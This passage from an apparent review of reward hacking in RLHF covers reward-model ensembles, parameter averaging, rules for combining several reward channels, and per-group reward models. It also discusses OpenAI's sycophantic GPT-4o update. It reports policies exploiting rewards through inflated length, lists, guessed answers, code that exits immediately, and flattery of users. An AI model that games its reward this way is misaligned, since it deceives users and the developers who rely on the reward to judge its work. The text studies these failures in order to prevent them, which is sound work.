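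Reinforcement learning again revealed failures that had not appeared with best-of-n. The next table gives the judge's average score for policies trained to write summaries. Each ensemble uses the mean of its members' rewards. The KL penalty weakens from left to right, which lets the policy optimise harder.

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
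| 220 million, shared pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million, separate pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million, single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million, shared pretraining | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million, separate pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion, single model | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion, shared pretraining | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion, separate pretraining | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

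With the smallest reward models, every policy got worse at the weakest penalty, though separate pretraining reduced the decline. At the middle size, only the ensemble with separate pretraining kept improving. At the largest size, no policy had yet started to decline by this measure, and the two kinds of ensemble did equally well.

The judge may have scored the results too highly, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated the results of ensembles above those of single models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

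### Hacks that every member rewards

The researchers then looked for ways the trained policies' responses differed sharply from the training data. They found five and tracked them using 770-million-parameter reward models that were pretrained separately.

| Task | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Helpful replies | Share of replies written as lists rose from about 8% to about 50% |
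| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest stretch of text copied from the post doubled |
| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| News summaries | Far fewer summaries included numbers |

The ensemble prevented none of these changes, because its members rewarded the same features. For Reddit posts, people had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training turned these preferences into large shifts. The news summaries moved in the opposite direction. A short summary with no numbers contains little that could contradict the article, so all the reward models scored such summaries highly, and ensembles brought only small gains on this task.

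Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data, so people's choices gave the reward models no obvious reason to favour them. Yet lists made up about half of the replies from policies trained on three of the five ensemble members individually, and from the policy trained on the ensemble's mean. Reward models can evidently share a preference that simple counts of annotators' choices don't reveal.

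Eisenstein and colleagues did not ask people whether each list or long summary was worse, and some lists are surely good answers. But if a policy writes half its replies as lists, its output is very different from anything the annotators judged, so agreement among the reward models is weak evidence that people would approve.

### Why the members agree when they are wrong

Reward models trained with different seeds may agree about unfamiliar responses, so an ensemble can fail to recognise them. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Near the boundary, small differences in how the models fit the data change their predictions. Further away, the models may all extend the same trend and therefore agree.

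Suppose, for example, that member $i$ adds $a_i$ points for each word beyond the usual length, and that across the ensemble these values have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.002. At $\ell$ extra words, these added points have a mean of $0.02\,\ell$ and a standard deviation of $0.002\,\ell$. Disagreement grows as answers get longer, but the mean grows ten times as fast, so the mean minus the standard deviation still rises by 0.018 points per word. The minimum also keeps rising as long as every $a_i$ is positive.

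A penalty on the variance does better in principle because the variance grows with the square of $\ell$. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the combined score is

$$0.02\,\ell - 0.5\,(0.002\,\ell)^2$$

which peaks where $0.02 = 0.000004\,\ell$, at 5,000 extra words. If a good summary is 40 words long, that protection comes much too late.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise attribute the surviving hacks to shared errors, which, by their theorem, a larger ensemble cannot remove.

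### Why the two papers reached different verdicts

The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, one gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the labels conflicted with its judgements only where noise had been added. Reversing labels as noise does not consistently bias the reward models, for example towards longer answers. It mostly makes them vary more, and ensembles are good at correcting that variation.

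Training on human labels can give every reward model in an ensemble the same error, and Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their tasks. Besides a T5 judge, they used a second judge and measured particular features of the responses. With the T5 judge alone, they would have detected less reward hacking, because it made some of the same errors as the reward models.

The two teams also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps in most experiments and recorded the gold score during training. In one 10,000-step test with a small KL penalty, the ensembles' results stayed stable. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL penalty. They argue that a policy partway through training may not have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence, which would make a reward model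 look safer than it is. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

The papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles usually beat single models, and neither found that an ensemble made the KL penalty unnecessary. They differ on aggregation rules, but cautious rules seem to help more when the ensemble's members are individually unreliable. In the T5 experiments, the mean was usually at or near the top, but the cautious rules did slightly better for the smaller models on Reddit summaries. Cautious rules also helped most in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments with noisy labels.

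### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring each response with five networks takes about five times the computing power, and several researchers have tried to get the same benefit with less. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, producing a single network that takes no more computing power to run than any one member.

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated neural networks normally gives a useless network. But Ramé and colleagues found that if two reward models started from the same pretrained network, a weighted average of their parameters gives a model at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies would predict. An equal mix of reward models with accuracies of 70% and 72%, for example, should score at least 71%. To make the models differ, the researchers varied the order of the data, the learning rate and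 other settings, and started the models from different points in an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

On a summarisation task, a policy trained on an averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the measure the researchers treated as the true preference. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, improved the results and delayed the collapse in quality, but did not prevent it.

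Averaging parameters also seems to handle wrong labels better. Each member memorises wrong labels differently. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging scores preserves what the members memorised, while averaging parameters keeps mainly what they have in common. But that can include a preference for length. The method also requires shared pretraining, so members can't differ in their pretraining, the source of variety that helped most in the T5 experiments.

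Another way to save computing power is to share most of the network. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, describe two earlier designs of this kind. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) put several linear scoring layers on one shared network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared such layers with small trainable adapters, known as LoRA, and found that ensembles of adapters were more effective against reward hacking. There is a simple reason to expect little from linear layers combined by the mean. If layer $i$ scores a response by multiplying the network's summary $h$ by weights $w_i$, then

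$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \cdot h = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\Big)\cdot h$$

so the average of $M$ layers is just another single layer. Only a rule that uses the differences between the scores, such as the minimum, can do something that one layer could not. Adapters change the summary itself, so their members can differ in what they notice about a response.

Fu and Xue's own method creates variety within one reward model. It copies parts of the network into eight "experts", trains them on preference data with one expert always active and the others switching on for different inputs, then averages them into a network of the original size. The table compares the resources needed for a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters.

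| Reward model | Training time | Scoring time relative to one model |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 hour | 1.00 |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 4.04 |
| Eight experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 2.39 |
| Eight experts, merged | 2 hours | 1.00 |

With the best setting, a policy trained on the merged model won 22.0% of comparisons against one trained on the mean of four reward models, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. With a different setting, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged model roughly matched the ensemble with a quarter of the scoring compute, but the gold score still declined after its peak. The single reward model used for comparison was also very weak, agreeing with people's judgements of helpfulness only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Large improvements over it are therefore weak evidence of what merging would add to a good reward model.

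### More members or more varied ones

Adding members to an ensemble soon stops helping if they are similar. Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from three members to four but usually little from four to five. Correlated errors may explain this. By the variance formula, five reward models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to only about 2. With a correlation of 0.2, five models are equivalent to 2.8. The T5 experiments are consistent with this, since five separately pretrained models did better than five that shared pretraining.

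Those T5 networks still had the same architecture, were pretrained on the same kind of text, and were trained on the same human comparisons. Reward models from different developers should differ more. A few experiments from 2026 use them, with mixed results.

Afrin and Shihab tested every possible panel of five evaluators from three model families. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and each panel chose one. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems, but choosing by the mean score of all five evaluators gave a correct answer for only 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single evaluator, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. No other aggregation rule did reliably better than the mean. The panel reduced inflated scores more clearly than it improved the choice of answers.

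We can't tell from their study whether mixing families is better than using one, because both of the two-member panels in a separate set of tests came from the same family. The results do show a difficulty with mixing, though. Two outside evaluators from different families ranked answers to the mathematics problems fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. Members that disagree this much may be measuring different things, in which case averaging their scores would combine those measures as well as cancel errors.

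The quality of the members also matters. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) pooled four small language models from three families to choose among answers to the same kind of mathematics problem. Each model scored an answer based on the probability it assigned to the text. They compared equal weights with weights tuned on 200 problems with known answers. The "best simple method" in the table picks the answer with the highest score from one model or the highest plain sum of scores, whichever worked best.

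| Model that wrote the answers | No selection | Equal weights | Best simple method | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Weighting the models equally worked better than no selection, but in three of the four cases it was clearly worse than the best simple method. When Gemma or Qwen2 wrote the answers, tuning gave Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four models, more than three times the weight of any other. When Phi-3.5 wrote the answers, the weaker models added almost nothing. A varied panel therefore helps most when its members are about equally good, or when the developer can set their weights using reliable answers, which developers seldom have for questions of style or helpfulness.

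Training a policy against an ensemble puts more optimisation pressure on the ensemble than using it to select among finished answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems without access to the correct answers, using other language models' assessments of its solutions as the reward. Replacing a single evaluator with several made the reward smoother. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had also happened with one evaluator. The policy appears to have found ways of writing solutions that all the evaluators scored highly.

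Large models from different developers may not be independent enough to prevent this. Afrin and Shihab cite two 2025 papers that document correlated failures across large model families, and a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli that, according to its title, found that nine judges amounted to two effective votes. However, direct evidence on large reward models is missing. Coste, Eisenstein, Fu and their colleagues tested ensembles whose members had at most 3 billion parameters, while the WorldPM researchers have trained single reward models with 72 billion. An experiment would settle much of what remains unclear if it trained policies against ensembles of large reward models, keeping the number of members fixed and varying only their families.

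## What happens when the combined rewards measure different qualities?

Most developers who combine rewards use a separate reward channel for each quality they want, such as being correct, short, safe or pleasant to read, rather than several copies of one reward model. The rule that combines the channels determines how much success on one makes up for failure on another. This rule can reduce reward hacking, but a poorly chosen one can cause it even when every channel measures a desirable quality.

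### Fixed weights

The simplest way to combine rewards is to multiply each one by a fixed weight and add the results. With fixed weights, a large enough gain in brevity always makes up for a loss of accuracy. This method also ignores that each reward is a proxy, reliable only up to a certain score.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for those points in a small experiment. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One channel measured how closely the line matched the real reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged the results by an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety. When they trained on either channel alone, this evaluation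 score rose and then fell. They define a channel's proxy point as its score when the evaluation score peaks. In the earlier example of a 100-word answer scored only on its explanation, the proxy point would be 7.1, the explanation's score when explanation and warnings get 50 words each.

The two proxy points also depended on each other. The researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both channels, and it peaked somewhere other than where the two separate peaks suggested. A developer therefore can't find each channel's limit in isolation. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem either, because one channel may pass its proxy point before another reaches its own.

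### Caps and constraints

Moskovitz and colleagues' remedy is to bring each channel up to its proxy point and no further. In one version, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting point while each channel's average score, $v_i$, reaches at least a threshold, $\theta_i$. Training looks for a solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu \ge 0}\;\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\big(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)$$

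The policy still maximises a weighted sum at any moment, but the weights $\mu_i$, called Lagrange multipliers, change during training. A channel's multiplier grows while the channel's score is below the threshold and shrinks towards zero once the score is above it. The score can still drift past the proxy point if training on another channel raises it. A stricter version requires the score to equal the threshold and lets the multiplier become negative, which penalises any further rise.

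Moskovitz and colleagues report that these constraints kept each channel within its useful range and improved the evaluation score, which stands in for the true reward. But finding the proxy points requires measuring that score repeatedly, which would be expensive with human judgements. The multipliers can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a reimplementation with a learned reward model, in which multipliers stayed high for too long after a channel had met its threshold. The smooth function that kept them between −1 and 1 caused the delay, so the researchers replaced it with a plain cut-off.

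In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a constraint to make a chatbot safer. Their annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall verdict. The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The safety labels taught the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, a zero point that comparisons alone don't provide. The researchers trained the chatbot to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit.

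After three rounds of training, the share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The constraint doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round also included new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison with fixed weights gives better evidence that the constraint itself helps. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training with five of these weights over-optimised one quality at the expense of the other. The two moderate weights, 1 and 2, avoided this but produced smaller improvements than the constrained method in GPT-4 evaluations.

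A constraint on the average cost can still allow seriously harmful answers. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and the harmful 10% have a cost of 9, the average is zero and the policy meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to constrain every answer, but found that hard to do with reinforcement learning, so they use an adjustable safety margin instead.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects that the mathematical guarantees for Lagrange multipliers hold only on average, and that it isn't possible to obtain them by averaging a large policy's parameters. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost is over the limit. This removes the moving multiplier, but the policy in the example would still pass.

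### Sums that act like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each score first:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score that channel $i$ gives to a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference on that quality. If the judgements of different qualities are independent of one another for a given prompt and response, the product of these probabilities is the chance that the response beats the reference on every quality. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum above, so a response gets a high total only if it does well on every quality.

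The next table compares two answers that have the same total under a plain sum.

| Answer | Chance of beating the reference on helpfulness | Chance of beating it on harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Chance of beating it on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

Training on the raw scores favours neither answer, but training on the transformed scores with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over the lopsided one by 1.8.

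The transformation also reduces the incentive to keep raising a score that is already high. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. A reward model can hardly distinguish the two reliably, yet training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, compared with 1.01 when training on transformed scores.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They scored responses with a larger reward model and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both qualities. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best of nine weighted sums, with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. When the policy had moved only a little from its starting point, the advantage seemed to come from balancing the two qualities. When it had moved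 further, the weighted sum led to reward hacking and the gap widened.

In tests on one quality at a time, the transformed reward also led to fewer needless lists and fewer replies that just told the user to see a professional. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid without the reference score made results worse.

The model used to judge the combined results was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors that they shared. The choice of reference value also matters. The researchers used the starting policy's median reward for best-of-n, but a higher value for helpfulness in reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that neither choice is likely to be the best.

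### Scaling each channel separately

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Unlike its variant Dr.GRPO, it divides each response's advantage over the group's average by the group's standard deviation. With several channels, a developer can do this for each one and then add the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{jk} - \bar r_k}{s_k}$$

In this formula, $r_{jk}$ is the score of response $j$ on channel $k$, and $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are that channel's average and standard deviation within the group. Separate scaling keeps a channel measured in large numbers from dominating, and it gives more credit for rare successes. For example, if one answer in eight is correct, being correct adds 2.65 to that answer's advantage, whereas being short adds only 0.38 if seven in eight are short.

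This extra credit can disappear when the channels conflict. Suppose the one correct answer is also the only long one. It gains 2.65 for being correct and loses 2.65 for being long. Each of the others loses 0.38 for being wrong and gains 0.38 for being short. Every advantage is then zero, so training on this group does not push the policy towards the correct answer.

### When the easier reward wins

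Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that conflicts between rewards can ruin the main task even if each reward is legitimate. They analyse a policy that can take an easy action, take an intended action, or do nothing useful. Each response can earn one point for correctness, the primary reward, and one for brevity, the auxiliary reward.

Two numbers describe the task. Compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that an action earns both rewards together. The primary success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that the intended action gives a correct answer in the remaining cases. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the easy action always gives a short answer, which is correct 10% of the time. The intended action gives an answer that is correct and short 10% of the time, correct but long 81% of the time, and neither 9% of the time. Under a plain sum, the average rewards are

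$$\text{easy: } 0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.10 \qquad \text{intended: } 0.1 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.01$$

The easy action earns the higher reward, although it is correct 10% of the time and the intended action is correct 91% of the time. The difference in reward, 0.09, is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$. It comes entirely from the cases in which the intended action fails to produce a correct answer, since the easy action always receives its point.

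Li and colleagues prove that this happens under every rule that treats the two channels alike, never lowers the reward for an extra success, and gives some credit for succeeding on one channel alone. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, GRPO ends up always choosing the easy action, whatever policy it starts from. The proof uses the average update at each step and leaves out sampling randomness.

The decline can take a long time to appear. In a simulation that started with 45% intended actions and 5% easy ones, the intended action became more common at first, and the easy action took about 10,000 steps to reach 99%. If the true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, it rises at first and then falls towards 0.19. Always choosing the intended action would have earned 0.83. The curve resembles over-optimisation of a single reward model, even though both qualities in this example are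 measured correctly.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers want. If they valued brevity as much as correctness, the easy action would be the right choice. With these numbers, it is the wrong choice if correctness is worth more than about 1.1 times as much as brevity, as it surely is in mathematics.

The theorem does not cover scaling each channel separately. In simulations with the same starting point, separate scaling led to the easy action at a compatibility of 0.1 but to the intended action at 0.2. The log-sigmoid sum would not help in this model. If a channel can only be 0 or 1, the transformation only changes the size of the gap between its two values, so the total is still a plain or weighted sum.

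### Counting brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for an auxiliary reward only when the response has earned the primary one:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

$R_P$ and $R_A$ are the primary and auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. The table below applies four rules to the two actions.

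| Rule | Average reward, easy action | Average reward, intended action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The minimum produces a tie because it does not count the 81% of cases in which the intended action is correct but long. The gate favours the intended action by a wide margin. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to that action for any positive $\lambda$, provided the action sometimes succeeds.

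Unequal weights may not solve the problem either, because GRPO can cancel them. Suppose none of the eight answers to a hard problem is correct and two are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so each short answer gets an advantage of 1.73, as it would with a weight of 0.5. On problems that the policy can't yet solve, it therefore learns only to be brief, however small the weight on brevity.

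Li and colleagues tested these rules by training Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems. In one setting, the auxiliary reward went to answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it went to any answer whose final number was negative, to simulate a faulty grader, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows the share of held-out problems that the policy solved within four attempts.

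| How training combined the rewards | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with reward for negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Plain sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Lagrange multipliers | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% |
| Each channel scaled separately | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
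| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

With the brevity reward, every rule except the gate led to answers of about nine tokens that were little more than guesses. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the plain sum replied only "1". The correct answer is 4, which the same model found in 205 tokens when trained on correctness alone. The gate lowered accuracy by about five percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, but shortened answers by 44%.

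The unequal weights worked for negative answers on this model but not on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which eventually gave almost only negative answers at every auxiliary reward weight from 0.1 to 0.5. A developer could not safely reuse weights tuned on one model for the other. The main comparison doesn't test unequal weights without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which might have worked better.

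The same thing happened in programming. Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for passing all the tests and for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. When trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, the model wrote programs that exited immediately 91% of the time. It solved 10.8% of problems within four attempts, compared with 45.9% before training and 58.5% when trained with the gate.

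Lagrange multipliers failed here but succeeded in *Safe RLHF*, possibly because the main rewards differ. Dai and colleagues' helpfulness model gives every answer a graded score, so even a weak policy can learn which of its answers are more helpful. A check on hard mathematics problems often gives every answer in a group the same zero. The thresholds and training algorithms also differed, and neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

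The gate works only if developers can trust the main channel. They can mostly trust a check against a known answer. For advice or conversation, though, the main channel would probably be a learned reward model, and if that model overrates flattery, the gate will pass flattering answers.

Li and colleagues offer a way to choose the main channel automatically. They train the policy briefly on each reward alone and pick the reward that moves it least from its starting point, reasoning that exploiting a flaw usually requires unusual behaviour. The method picked correctness in every test, but they warn that a small shift doesn't prove that a reward matches what people want. For example, a reward for answering in English would barely change a model that already does so, and might well be picked over correctness.

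### A trap on the way to a good policy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related failure with a different cause. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics using a reward that weighted accuracy, format and length equally. The policy learned to give short, neatly formatted, wrong answers, so between steps 35 and 40 the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

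Their explanation is that a sum hides which rewards a response earned, so a correct answer in the wrong format can score the same as a wrong answer in the right format. Format and length are also easier to learn than accuracy, so responses that satisfy only those two soon fill the groups that GRPO compares. Few groups then contain a correct answer, so the policy gets little feedback that would lead it back to accuracy.

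In Li and colleagues' model, the easy action has the highest average reward, but in this experiment a response that is correct, well formatted and short would earn 3 points, compared with 2 for the shortcut. The policy that maximises the summed reward may therefore be a good one that training fails to reach. If so, training needs to proceed differently, though what it ultimately rewards may not need to change.

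Yuan and colleagues accordingly adjust the weights during training. With $K$ channels, the weight on channel $i$ is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

$S_i$ is large when the channel's average score is below that of the others, $V_i$ is large when its scores vary a lot relative to their average, and $P_i$ is large when it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length average 0.95, all three rewards are either 0 or 1, and none is improving. With the paper's default settings, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.8 and the others about 0.1 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then gets a total reward of 0.2, compared with 2 in an unweighted sum, while a correct answer that fails on format and length gets 2.8 instead of 1.

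The table gives the average scores on three mathematics benchmarks, out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counting double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Equal weights, channels scaled separately | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Only the adaptive weights made the model more accurate than it was before training, but they worsened its format and length scores. The plain average of all three scores was higher with fixed weights. When proximal policy optimisation replaced GRPO, equal fixed weights gave an accuracy of 54.3, so much of the drop in accuracy seems to depend on how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Separate scaling did much better here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, though it left the model slightly less accurate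 than before training.

On questions that required cited sources, switching from fixed to adaptive weights raised Qwen3-4B's correctness from 38.4 to 43.7 and its citation score from 63.7 to 74.6. On open-ended conversation, the overall gain was only 0.6 points. The conversation result is weak evidence about reward hacking, because the reward model that scored the final answers was also the one used in training.

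Unlike the gate, adaptive weighting does not require anyone to name a main channel, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method balances rewards without checking whether they are valid. If a faulty grader rewarded negative answers, for example, the policy would at first earn that reward very rarely, and the method would presumably raise its weight.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chatbots on many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Their behaviour depends on which signals are used and how they are weighted. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on April 25, 2025, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

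The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the shift larger.

This can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and user ratings score it 2 points above. If the two weights add up to one, the honest answer gets the higher combined reward as long as user ratings have less than a third of the weight. Above a third, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, and training then makes it steadily more common.

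OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward was based on. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for flattery to its release process.

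The case is less clear-cut than the experiments. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The user-rating reward was itself biased, so the combination was not the only cause. OpenAI has not disclosed its primary signal or the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether combining the same rewards differently would have prevented the problem.

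## Does modelling groups of people separately protect against reward hacking?

Developers can give each group of people its own reward model and then choose openly how to settle disagreements between groups, instead of leaving that to the Bradley–Terry loss. Experiments suggest that this can serve minorities better than a pooled reward model, but there is much less evidence that it stops a policy from exploiting the reward models' errors.

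### Combining judgements before or after fitting

Conitzer and colleagues suggest two places to combine people's judgements. One is before fitting the reward model. Several people rank the responses to each prompt, a voting rule combines their rankings into one, and developers fit an ordinary reward model to the result. This lets developers choose the voting rule, whereas standard fitting commits them to something close to the Borda count. But the policy still trains against one fitted score and can exploit that score's errors.

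The other place is after fitting. Here the reward model takes a description of the annotator as an extra input and predicts how that person would rate a response. Developers run it on descriptions $f_1, \dots, f_N$ of a representative sample of the people affected, and combine the predictions:

$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\ \dots,\ \psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

In this formula, $\psi$ is the predicted rating and $W$ is an aggregation rule, such as the mean or the median. If older people are a tenth of the annotators but a third of the users, they can still make up a third of the sample. But all $N$ predictions come from one network, so they can easily contain the same mistake.

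The aggregation rule also affects whether people have a reason to report honestly. Suppose three evaluators would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6. If the first reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to that evaluator's honest rating, but the median stays at 6. Misreporting never helps under the median if evaluators care only about bringing each response's combined rating closer to their honest one.

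Training compares responses with each other, however, and evaluators can still benefit from exaggerating in those comparisons. Suppose one evaluator rates response P 7 and response Q 6, a second rates them 5 and 9, and a third rates both 4. The medians are 5 for P and 6 for Q, so Q wins. If the first evaluator, who prefers P, instead reports 0 for Q, Q's median drops to 4 and P wins.

### Training for the worst-off group

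Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. During training, the program repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the policy's responses the lowest average score, then updates the policy to raise that group's score.

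If nobody has recorded the groups, a program can look for them. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, and someone must still choose the number of groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model. GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, split equally between two groups with different preferences, and by the fourth round the program had assigned all of them to the correct group. GPT-4 then judged the trained policies against the original model on 50 prompts, from each group's point of view. The researchers did this for three pairs of groups. The table compares the results with those from pooled reward models trained on equal groups and on groups where the first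 had ten times as many annotators as the second.

| Group | Win rate, worst-off training | Win rate, pooled, equal groups | Win rate, pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Pair 2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
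| Pair 3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

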